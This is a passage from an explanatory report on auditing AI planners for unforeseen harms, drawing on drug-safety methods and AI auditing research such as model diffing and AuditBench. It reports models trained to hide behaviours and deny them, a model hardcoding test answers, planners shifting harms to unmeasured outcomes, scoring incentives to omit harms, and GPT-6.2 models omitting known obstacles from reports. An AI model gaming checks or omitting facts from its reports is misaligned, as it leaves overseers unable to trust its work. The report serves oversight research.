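The laws that require monitoring are recent and mostly narrow. Mengesha and colleagues described them as they stood in May 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, providers of "high-risk" systems must collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must also report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks report to the EU's AI Office. The Act does not specify how to analyse the data, and nobody has to combine or publish the reports. The Act's definition of a serious incident also excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

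In the United States, California's law on frontier AI has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover only a few developers of the most advanced models. *New York RAISE Act*, an article by The Paypers (November 2026), says California gives these developers 15 days to report an incident and New York will give them 72 hours. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027.

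The California and New York laws cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and they do not require the reports to be made public. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the GPT-4o update under either law. Nor would a hospital timetable that delayed a few hundred diagnoses qualify, although the same number of injuries in a drug trial would be a scandal.

### Comparing a model's answers before and after a change

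A developer does not have to wait for reports, because it can compare the old and new versions of a model before releasing the new one. The difficulty is to find differences that nobody thought to test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use other language models to do this:

1. They sort a large set of prompts into groups with similar subjects and have both versions answer the same prompts.
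2. They divide the prompts in each group into two parts.
3. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one part and writes a hypothesis about how the versions differ. For example, it might write that the new version apologises more.
4. Another language model reads the hypothesis and then judges answers from the other part, without knowing which version wrote them. It gives each answer a score from 0 to 100, according to which version the hypothesis suggests.
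5. A statistical test shows whether these scores distinguish the two versions better than chance. The researchers control the false discovery rate at 5% across all the hypotheses from one set of prompts.

The method thus uses a confirmation sample and corrects for testing many hypotheses, as a careful scan of hospital records would. It costs about nine cents per hypothesis. Pope and colleagues measure how well a hypothesis works by its AUC. This is the probability that the judge's scores correctly order two answers, one picked at random from each version. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

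The first test of the method used deliberately created differences. It compared a Gemini model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas with the same model without the instruction. The prompts covered only the other 35 personas, so that they would not reveal the assigned one. The test was run four times for each persona. On average, 34.6 of the 35 groups of prompts produced a confirmed hypothesis, with a mean AUC of 0.94. About 65% of the groups produced one that correctly described the persona, and every run produced at least one such correct hypothesis.

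This test was fairly easy because an instruction to adopt a persona can affect almost every answer, and a run counted as a success if any one of up to 35 hypotheses was right. Three real changes to models were harder tests. The table shows how many hypotheses Pope and colleagues confirmed with each of three sets of prompts, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Prompts that may elicit stereotypes (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
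|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

DeepSeek trained a small Llama model on reasoning written by its R1 model. The new version reasoned step by step, as expected. It also rejected harm and deception more consistently, which was a beneficial side effect.

For the second change, Pope and colleagues edited ten facts directly in another Llama model. Afterwards the model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One edit concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, which probably explains some of this. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test that recorded only whether the model answered "yes" or "no" showed almost no change.

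The third model had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. An auditor who used only the statements about personality would have found no difference. On the prompts about stereotypes, which ask for facts about many people and groups, the model left more blanks and made more mistakes. The effect was mild, with an AUC of at most 0.644.

The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts, much as a scan of hospital records depends on what someone has recorded. The method also studies typical answers to single prompts, so it can miss rare failures and those that develop over a long conversation. A confirmed hypothesis may still have wrong details, because the judge can use it to tell the versions apart if enough of it is true.

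The GPT-4o update would have been a promising case for this method, since it changed ordinary answers and OpenAI had both versions. It might have shown that the new version agreed with users more often and praised them more warmly. Someone would still have had to recognise this as a problem while users in the A/B test seemed pleased.

### Comparing what happens inside two models

Researchers can also compare models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. A crosscoder is a program that learns to describe the activations of two models as recurring patterns, called features. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) built a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model alone. They then strengthened or weakened these features to see how the model's answers changed.

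Researchers found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model. Strengthening it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. In Llama 3.1 8B, an American model, they found a feature for claims of American superiority. Earlier research had led them to expect political features like these, but they also found an unexpected feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

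The method is not very consistent. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five versions of the crosscoder for Qwen and Llama, with different settings or random starting points. All five found the broad feature for agreement with the Communist Party and four found the one for American superiority, but only two or three found each of several narrower features about Chinese politics. Most of the features that seemed to belong to only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend the method for an initial search, followed by other tests to check what it finds.

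They also suggest that comparing models in this way could have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. This is less convincing, because they report that crosscoders can struggle to compare a model with a further-trained version of itself, and the GPT-4o update was closer to that case than to a comparison between two unrelated models.

### Searching one model for hidden behaviour

Sometimes an auditor has no earlier version of a model to compare it with. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could discover a behaviour by investigating a single model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, which used Claude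 Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful additional tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had another model write many varied fragments of text, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the suspect model's activations helped less.

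The agent's success depended strongly on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time with the hardest, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received stronger training against confessing. With these models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

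Some tools failed because the agent used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs where it had a simpler version of the text-completion tool, it never tried it. Other tools produced false leads that distracted the agent from questions that would have worked. The agent also overlooked good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. A tool showed activity related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

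More capable agents may well do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberately implanted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise naturally. All 56 models also had an implanted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

### Predicting side effects from training data

Developers could avoid some surprises if they could predict them from their training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic discovered after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that data about business skills had made the model more dishonest. Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine learning researchers to read samples from various datasets and choose which of eight behaviours training on the data would cause.

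The researchers were right in 63% of trials, and a frontier language model was right in 86%. Random guessing would have been right half the time, because many of the datasets caused several of the behaviours. 67% of the datasets made a model more likely to resist being shut down, so someone who always gave that answer would have beaten the researchers. Ye and colleagues also scored the answers by accepting only the behaviour that each dataset was meant to cause. By that measure, the researchers scored 21% and the language model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

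The language model clearly did better than the human experts. But both chose from a short list that contained a correct answer, an advantage that the writer of a forecast record doesn't have.

### From a changed answer to a harmful plan

Automated comparisons detect changes in what a model writes or computes, but they do not measure what happens to people when officials carry out a plan the model proposed. Suppose the city replaces the AI system that plans its hospital timetable with a newer version. Before the new timetable takes effect, engineers could give both versions the same patient records and discover that the new one puts many more appointments before eight in the morning. That finding would be useful, but it would not show whether early appointments cause people to miss dialysis. The answer depends on when the buses run and who can take a relative to hospital, and the city can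 learn it only from patients and their records.

If the city keeps the same version, there may be no change to detect. The system could propose a harmful timetable in its first week and behave the same way for years.

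## Deciding whether the plan caused an unforeseen effect

Suppose the city's new timetable moved many dialysis sessions to the early morning. Four months later, an analyst notices that emergency departments have admitted more dialysis patients than usual with dangerously high potassium, which builds up in the blood when patients miss a session. This is a signal, but the timetable may not be the cause. The increase could be due to chance, doctors may have started testing for potassium more often, or a private clinic may have closed and sent its sickest patients to the city. The analyst has to estimate how many of these admissions would have happened under the old timetable.

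### Observed and expected cases

An observed-versus-expected analysis starts from the background rate. Say the city has 1,500 dialysis patients, and in earlier years its hospitals recorded 3 such admissions per 100 patients per year. Four months is a third of a year, so the patients have spent 1,500 × 1/3 = 500 person-years under the new timetable. The expected number of admissions is

500 × 3/100 = 15.

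The hospitals admitted 27 patients, so the ratio of observed to expected cases is 27/15 = 1.8. If the admissions are independent, a count of 27 is compatible with a true average from 17.8 to 39.3 (the 95% interval for a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events). Dividing both ends by 15 gives an interval of 1.2 to 2.6 for the ratio. The lower end is above 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation. *Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination*, a German analysis, treats a result like this only as a signal that needs further study.

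The interval allows for chance variation in the count, but it takes the background rate as exactly right. An error of a factor of two changes the conclusion:

| True background rate per 100 person-years | Expected admissions | Observed ÷ expected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 to 5.2 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| 6 | 30 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.3 |

The true rate might be 6 if hospital staff used to miscode half of these admissions and new software stopped this. In that case there was no excess. The observed count can also be wrong. For drugs and vaccines, it usually comes from spontaneous reports, and if people report only half the cases, the ratio will be half what it should be.

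Errors of this size are realistic. *Background incidence rates from electronic healthcare databases for vaccine safety monitoring* (Gandhi-Banga, Serradell and colleagues, 2025) describes large differences between databases in the background rates of the same illnesses. It advises analysts to take the background rate and the rate after vaccination from the same database. The period matters as well. *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults*, a Scottish study, compared rates from three periods because the COVID-19 pandemic might have changed how often hospitals recorded each illness.

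An analyst can also use the rate for the wrong illness. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025) reports that a regulator asked one vaccine maker to include sepsis when it searched for cases of a rare inflammatory syndrome. The syndrome affects about 0.5 to 2 in 100,000 children a year after COVID-19, while sepsis affects 300 to 600 in 100,000 adults, so the resulting ratio was meaningless.

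Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, measured how often such comparisons produce false alarms. They chose 93 outcomes that vaccines could not plausibly cause, known as negative controls, and looked for them in four large American databases after flu, shingles and HPV vaccinations. A sound method would flag about 5% of these outcomes. The simplest comparisons flagged between 30% and 100%, depending on the vaccine and database. Adjusting for age and sex helped somewhat, but 12 of 13 such analyses still flagged at least 40%. One likely reason is that people who get vaccinated are already seeing a doctor, who may diagnose other things. Using background rates from the weeks after an ordinary doctor's visit reduced the false alarms in some databases and increased them in others.

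Li and colleagues also used the negative controls to correct the method. If outcomes that a vaccine cannot affect typically have ratios of 1.5, a ratio of 1.5 for a suspected harm is unremarkable. This calibration reduced false alarms to about the intended rate, but the method then missed more of the effects that the researchers had added to the data.

During the pandemic, European regulators required vaccine makers to calculate these ratios for dozens of listed conditions, often monthly. By late 2023 some reports contained more than 600. Serradell and colleagues, most of whom work for the companies that had to produce the reports, say that none of the raised ratios led to a confirmed new harm. The ratios were more useful once doctors suspected a particular harm. For example, the overall ratio for myocarditis looked normal, but separate ratios for young men after a second dose were high.

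### Vandenbroucke's argument

A comparison with the past cannot separate the plan from everything else that changed. It would be better to compare people whom the plan affected with similar people whom it did not, and ideally a trial would assign them at random. For an unforeseen harm there is rarely a suitable trial, since nobody knew to run one. Vandenbroucke (2008), in *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science*, argues that this matters less than one might think:

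1. Observational studies of a treatment's benefits suffer from confounding by indication, because doctors give more treatment to patients with a worse outlook.
2. This bias needs a link between the reasons for treatment and the patient's risk of the outcome being studied.
3. Doctors cannot allocate a treatment by a risk they do not foresee, and an unexpected side effect usually has nothing to do with the illness they are treating.
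4. Treated and untreated patients should therefore have similar underlying risks of that side effect, and observational data on it can be as valid as data from a trial.

His example is a rash caused by the antibiotic ampicillin in a patient who has never taken a similar drug. The doctor cannot predict the rash, so ordinary medical records can show how often it happens. Researchers have also found comparisons that are close to random for other reasons. To find out whether radiotherapy damages the heart, they compared women with cancer in the left breast, whose hearts received more radiation, with women who had it in the right.

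Vandenbroucke's trust in observational research depends on how haphazardly people came to be exposed. Genes are inherited almost at random, while vegetarians differ from other people in education, income and interest in their health. For exposures between these extremes, he would ask whether researchers can list the most important differences between the groups, measure them accurately and adjust for them.

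### Where the premises fail

Doctors can prescribe a treatment more often to patients at higher risk of some harm without considering that risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin, which doctors often prescribe late in the course of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high. Insulin may then appear to cause heart attacks.

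This can happen even when the side effect seems unrelated to the illness. *Oral anticoagulants and risk of acute liver injury* compared liver injuries among people taking newer and older anti-clotting drugs. The researchers expected little confounding by indication, because liver injury is not a reason to choose either type of drug. But doctors had tended to give the newer drugs to younger, healthier patients, so the researchers had to adjust for those differences. Doctors can also give new drugs to the frailest patients. *Prescription channeling of COX-2 inhibitors and traditional nonselective nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* describes how doctors steered patients at high risk of side effects towards a new class of painkillers.

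Doctors may also begin to suspect the harm. *Propensity Score Estimation to Address Calendar Time-Specific Channeling in Comparative Effectiveness Research* examines the antipsychotic olanzapine, which had been the subject of an FDA safety warning. After such a warning, doctors may avoid giving the drug to patients who seem most vulnerable, which will make it look safer than it is. To correct for this, the researchers matched patients using a separate model of prescribing for each period. An auditor could also use only data from before the first warning.

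The argument may no longer hold once doctors know about a harm, as blood clots from hormone treatment show. Because doctors in the 1960s disregarded this risk when prescribing hormone replacement therapy, researchers could later make fair comparisons, as the James Lind Library explains. Doctors now consider the risk of clots when choosing contraceptives. *Signal of venous thromboembolism with ethinyl estradiol vs natural estrogens* cites two studies in which users of pills with natural oestrogens had a higher risk to begin with, perhaps because doctors had chosen those pills for women at higher risk. When researchers adjusted for this, the natural oestrogens looked even safer by comparison.

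Besides confounding by indication, bias can arise when people who feel unwell on a drug stop taking it, which leaves the long-term users unusually healthy. This bias could hide a harm, and it probably explains why several drugs, including statins, seemed to protect against dementia until trials showed otherwise.

### Checking observational studies against trials

In 2006, Panagiotis Papanikolaou, Georgia Christidi and John Ioannidis published a comparison of estimates of harm from randomised trials and observational studies. They began with 66 specific harms for which large randomised trials had produced data, and found observational studies of at least 4,000 people for 15 of them. They could compare the number of extra cases per person treated for eight harms, and the observational studies gave the smaller number for six of these. They could compare relative risks for 13 harms, and the trials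 gave the larger increase for eight of these. The relative risks from the two kinds of study differed by more than a factor of two for seven of the 13.

One explanation is that trial staff look for side effects and record them carefully, while busy doctors miss some. If so, a harm that appears in routine records may well be larger than it looks. But in a commentary on the study, Vandenbroucke pointed out that most of these harms were predictable, such as bleeding caused by drugs that prevent clotting. Doctors can avoid giving such drugs to people who bleed easily, which would also make the observational estimates smaller. We can therefore learn little from the study about harms that nobody foresaw, the kind his argument concerns.

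Later comparisons have been larger. *Meta-analyses of Adverse Effects Data Derived from Randomised Controlled Trials* (Golder, Loke and Bland, 2011) covered 58 comparisons of harms and found that relative risks from trials were on average 1.03 times those from observational studies, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.15. *An empirical comparison of the harmful effects for randomized controlled trials* (Dai, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues, 2023) matched 119 pairs of studies by size and also found no average difference. However, the spread in the data implies that the two estimates differed by more than a factor of two in over half the pairs. Many of the studies were small, so chance could explain this spread, but someone who has only one study can still take little reassurance from an average close to 1.

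Research mainly on benefits has found similar results. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of study on 346 questions about drugs. It found no consistent bias, but the results differed by at least a factor of two on 35% of the questions. Careful design seems to help. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 106 cases in which researchers used existing data to imitate a particular trial. The results agreed within the limits of chance in 79% of all cases, and in 87% of the 62 that imitated the trial closely.

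A large suspected effect is easier to attribute to the plan than a small one. Collins and MacMahon argued in 2001 that observational studies have little role in assessing moderate effects, because the studies' biases can be as large as the effects themselves. Many biases could explain an apparent 10% rise in heart attacks under a plan, but few could make a rare illness appear ten times as common.

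### When the planner chose who bears the risk

Vandenbroucke's argument depends on whoever allocates the treatment not knowing about the harm. An AI system that plans a timetable may have predicted a harm that is not in its written forecast. The harm is still unforeseen by the definition used for plans, but the system could have taken it into account when deciding who got which appointment.

Suppose that early dialysis sessions double the share of sessions people miss:

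| | Afternoon sessions missed | Early sessions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a car | 2% | 4% |
| Patients without a car | 8% | 16% |

If the system predicts this, it may sensibly give the early sessions to patients with cars and the afternoon sessions to everyone else. An auditor who compares the two groups will find that patients miss 4% of early sessions and 8% of afternoon ones. Early sessions will appear to halve the rate of missed sessions when they actually double it. The system could produce this result without intending to hide anything or making an explicit prediction about dialysis, if it had only learned from old records that people in certain postcodes keep early appointments.

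An auditor therefore should not assume that an AI system allocated appointments without regard to a harm just because the forecast record omits it. Doctors' reasons often go unrecorded, but the city can keep the exact data that the system used and compare patients whose data were the same. If the system always treats such patients identically, however, none of them will have different appointments to compare.

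Officials can solve this by holding a lottery for the early sessions among a group of patients for whom either time seems acceptable. Apart from their session times, the two halves of this group would then differ only by chance, whatever the system had predicted. The lottery has to be in place before the timetable starts, and its results apply only to patients like those who entered it.

### Plans with no comparison group

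Many plans affect everyone at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The easiest remedy is to introduce the plan in stages. If ten hospitals adopt the timetable in random order, one a month, investigators can compare those that have switched with those still waiting. A flu epidemic would affect both groups, but a harm caused by the timetable should appear at each hospital after it switches. Ten hospitals can start in 3,628,800 orders, so a rise in harm that closely follows the actual order is unlikely to be a coincidence. With only four hospitals there are 24 possible orders, and even a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

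If the whole city has already switched, an analyst can use an interrupted time series. Suppose the monthly number of falls on the wards had been rising by one each month for years and reached 60 in the month before the change. If this trend continues, the monthly average will go from 54.5 in the year before to 66.5 in the year after, a rise of 22% that the timetable did not cause. To allow for the trend, the analyst fits a line to the earlier months, extends it past the change, and looks for a sudden jump or a steeper slope. This method accounts for steady trends, but it cannot separate the timetable's effect from that of anything else that began in the same month.

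Even if no other city resembles this one closely enough for comparison, a mixture might. In a synthetic control, the analyst finds weights that make the mixture match this city's past, such as 60% city A and 40% city B. If A later has 50 falls a month and B has 70, the prediction for this city is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58. If it actually has 70, the estimated harm is 12 falls a month. To judge whether this could be luck, the analyst repeats the calculation for, say, 19 cities that kept their old timetables. If none of them has such a large gap, this city ranks first of 20, which would happen by chance 5% of the time. The method can fail if the other cities use the same AI system, because they may have the same harm.

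Negative controls are useful with all of these designs. Appointment times should not affect how many people get appendicitis. If admissions for appendicitis rose as much as those for high potassium, the analyst should look for a change in record-keeping or in the population. Li and colleagues used dozens of negative controls, and a city would also want several, since any one could rise by chance.

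### Withdrawing the plan

Doctors often test a suspected side effect by stopping the drug. If a rash disappears and then returns when the patient takes the drug again, the drug is very probably the cause. The city could likewise restore the old dialysis sessions and see whether the admissions fall.

Withdrawing a plan can look more successful than it was, because officials are most likely to do it when the figures are at their worst, and unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. Officials should write down beforehand how far the admissions ought to fall and by when. How long the fall takes depends on the harm. Thalidomide did its damage about eight months before birth, so after its withdrawal in November 1961 nobody could have expected fewer affected births until the following summer. The test is useless for a cancer that takes decades to develop. Some harms are also permanent, so the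 auditor has to look for fewer new cases instead of recovery in the old ones.

### From the search to a new test

If the analyst found the potassium admissions by scanning 200 outcomes, the evidence is weaker than it seemed. When 15 cases are expected, the chance of 27 or more is about 0.3%. Among 200 outcomes, we would expect about 0.7 to look this bad by luck alone.

Vandenbroucke thinks trials owe part of their good reputation to the ideas they test. Suppose a study detects 80% of real effects and has a 5% false alarm rate. If half the ideas it tests are true, 94% of its positive results will be correct. If only one idea in 100 is true, 14% will be. A search for unforeseen harms mostly tests ideas that are false, so its findings need replication. Vandenbroucke recommends replicating an observational study with a different design, because repeating it in the same way may repeat its biases.

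For the city, this suggests the following order of work:

1. Record the signal, including how many outcomes the search covered.
2. Read the individual cases to remove duplicates, coding errors and admissions that began before the timetable did.
3. Compare observed and expected cases using several plausible background rates.
4. Check the result with another design and with negative controls.
5. If the signal survives, write it down as a new prespecified endpoint and test it on data that played no part in the search.

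The new endpoint might be at least 23 potassium admissions among the city's dialysis patients in the next four months. If the timetable does no harm and 15 are expected, the chance of reaching 23 is about 3%. If the true rate is 1.8 times the expected rate, the chance is about 80%. But luck may have exaggerated the first result, and if the true rate is only 1.4 times the expected rate, the chance drops to 36%. A count below 23 would not show that the timetable is harmless.

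Waiting for this result could mean about 12 more emergency admissions. The city could instead return a random half of its clinics to the old sessions and predict fewer admissions there. This would protect some patients at once and provide a proper comparison group. But at a ratio of 1.8, the city would see only about seven or eight admissions in that half and 13 or 14 in the other over four months, so a clear answer might take a year or more. Missed sessions are much more common, so if the city also named them as an endpoint, it might know within weeks whether the early start was keeping people away.

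## Harms the planner foresaw but did not record

If the new tests confirm that early dialysis sessions put patients in hospital, officials will want to know why the forecast did not mention it. The planner may have known and left it out. Of the five ways a harm can be missing from a forecast, this one fits the comparison with drug safety least well. A drug's side effects depend on its chemistry and the patient's body, not on what a regulator decides to check. But a planner who knows which outcomes officials will check can keep changing the plan until those outcomes look good, and this may shift the harm to outcomes nobody measures.

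### Choosing the best of many plans

This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a hospital timetable can have ten problems. The city measures five, such as long waits and cancelled operations, but has no records of the other five, such as lost wages and exhausted relatives. Each draft timetable has a 50% chance of each problem, independently of the rest, so the average draft has 2.5 measured and 2.5 unmeasured problems. An AI system writes 100 drafts and proposes the one with the fewest measured problems.

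A single draft has a 1 in 32 chance of having no measured problems, so the chance that at least one of the 100 has none is

1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96, or 96%.

The winning draft will therefore almost always look perfect. It will still have 2.5 unmeasured problems on average, because the search did not account for them. The city is better off than with an average draft, but nearly all its remaining problems are unmeasured.

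The outcome is worse if fixing one problem causes another. Suppose every draft has exactly five of the ten problems, because moving an appointment always inconveniences somebody, and the drafts differ only in which five. Of the 252 possible combinations, one has no measured problems and 25 have only one, so the draft with the fewest measured problems out of 100 will almost certainly have at most one.

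| | Measured problems | Unmeasured problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Best of 100, problems independent | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| Best of 100, always five problems | 0.7 | 4.3 |

In the last row, the search has only moved the problems to outcomes that the city does not measure, without reducing their number.

Selecting plans by their measured outcomes can also reduce unmeasured harm. If long journeys cause both missed appointments and lost wages, people will probably also lose less pay under a timetable with fewer missed appointments. An auditor therefore needs to know roughly how measured and unmeasured outcomes are related before being reassured by good measured results.

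Drug companies also select, screening many compounds and dropping those that fail. But they can't redesign a drug halfway through a trial, while an AI system can redraft a timetable thousands of times in an afternoon. OpenAI's GPT-4o update went through a similar selection, because the company trained it and then tested it partly on user ratings.

### Heart attacks in the VIGOR trial

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, as gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Its VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with one of these, naproxen, in people with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib did better on the main endpoint, serious stomach and bowel trouble. The investigators also counted heart attacks, but only up to 10 February 2000, about a month before they stopped counting stomach events. Between the two dates, three more people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, and nobody on naproxen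 did. The article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November left these three out.

Five years later the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, published the figures both ways:

| | Person-years in each group | Heart attacks on rofecoxib | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three | about 2,315 | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.4 to 17.4) |
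| With the three | about 2,700 | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.7 to 20.1) |

Adding the three omitted heart attacks hardly changes the overall result. At the earlier rate, about 2.8 would have been expected on rofecoxib in the extra time. The omission mattered more for patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin for their hearts, who accounted for 96% of patient time in the trial. Among them, there were nine heart attacks on rofecoxib against four in the comparison group without the three cases, and 12 against four with them. Chance could still explain either difference, but the article's conclusion was that these patients differed in risk from those who needed aspirin, and the editors called that conclusion misleading.

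The article also presented the difference in heart attack rates as a benefit of naproxen instead of a harm of rofecoxib. Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain a fivefold difference. In observational studies, it was associated with a reduction of about 14%.

The editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA made updated data public, but had assumed that the authors learned of them too late. Then lawyers suing Merck obtained a memo dated 5 July 2000, which showed that at least two authors had known about the heart attacks four and a half months before publication and at least two weeks before submitting their first revision. Curfman and colleagues also discovered from a computer disk that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission.

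Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after the prespecified cut-off and so did not belong in the primary analysis. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the article's authors, told the trade magazine Pharm Exec that the trial's independent safety board had chosen the date. This defence has some force, because prespecification is meant to stop investigators from moving a cut-off after seeing the results. But it explains only why the primary analysis excluded the three cases. The authors could have left that analysis unchanged and added a sentence about the later heart attacks and the different cut-off for stomach events.

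The FDA had approved rofecoxib in 1999, so the omission affected what doctors were told later, not the forecast at approval. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 because of a different trial, in 2,587 people with a history of bowel polyps. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* reports that treatment in that trial ended early because of harm to the heart and blood vessels. The comparison group took a placebo, so nobody could attribute the difference to naproxen.

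### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The VIGOR article left out some of the existing data, whereas almost nobody outside Volkswagen had the relevant data on its diesel cars until some researchers collected it.

American regulators tested cars for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, by running them on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesels passed. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation had commissioned the work, hoping to show European regulators how clean American diesels were. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it.

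In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the official test, from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only then. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software. Running the controls fully all the time would have used more fuel in some models and, in others, more of a fluid that owners had to refill. Volkswagen thus improved outcomes that drivers would notice by allowing higher emissions, which they would not notice.

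Volkswagen's engineers intended to deceive, but laboratory and road results can also differ legally. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that new European cars used about 9% more fuel on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 40% more in 2015. Manufacturers had learned to exploit loopholes in the test, for example by using special tyres and testing at favourable temperatures. The EU has since added road tests to the approval of new models.

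### What an honest forecast costs

The way an auditor scores forecasts can itself give the planner a reason to leave harms out. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a planner correctly believes that a harm has probability *p* and lists it at *p*, its expected score is

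*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

Recording a harm with a 5% probability adds an expected 0.0475 to the planner's total Brier score, even if the 5% is correct. Leaving the harm out adds nothing, because there is no forecast to score. A planner that minimizes its total will therefore omit every harm it is unsure about, even if its probabilities are perfect.

The auditor could instead treat each omission as a forecast of zero. If the harm then happens and the auditor finds it, the score is 1. With a probability *d* of finding it, the expected cost of the omission is *dp*, and listing the harm is better only if

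*p*(1 − *p*) < *dp*, which means *d* > 1 − *p*.

For the 5% harm, the auditor would have to find more than 95% of omitted harms that occur. Few searches come close to that. The remaining option is to charge a penalty *K* for each discovered omission instead of the usual 1. The expected cost of omitting the harm becomes *dpK*, so listing pays if

*K* > (1 − *p*)/*d*.

The table applies this to the 5% harm.

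| Chance of finding the omitted harm | Cost of listing | Cost of omitting, without extra penalty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0475 | 0.0500 | above 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.0475 | 0.0250 | above 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.0475 | 0.0100 | above 4.75 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | above 19 |

This illustration does not describe any real planner. It assumes that the planner knows *p*, cares only about its expected score, and cannot change *d*, and that the auditor always notices when a listed harm happens. The result depends heavily on that last assumption. If the auditor had the same chance *d* of noticing listed and omitted harms, the planner would do best to list the harm but understate its probability as *dp*, the chance that it happens and is noticed. The expected penalty would be *dp*(1 − *dp*), which is less than the *dp* expected from omitting it. The planner is tempted to omit the harm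 because listing it makes the auditor more likely to notice it.

The planner may also want its plan approved. Listing the 5% harm might make refusal more likely, and the planner might count that added risk as a loss of 0.1 on the same scale. With a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty would then have to exceed 14.75 instead of 4.75.

A large penalty also falls on planners who never thought of the harm, because the auditor usually can't tell whether they knew about it. It also rewards plans whose harms are hard to find, since those have a low *d*. Nobody knows *d* very well, because the count leaves out omissions that auditors never discover.

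### Omissions in AI systems' reports

There is some direct evidence that AI systems leave relevant facts out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these two models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's summary that both were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

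Omitting an obstacle differs from concealing a harm, because a missing file hurts nobody by itself and the models in these tests were not asked to forecast how a plan would affect people. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", but a model can leave something out of a report without aiming to mislead. For instance, it may have learned that short, confident reports get better ratings.

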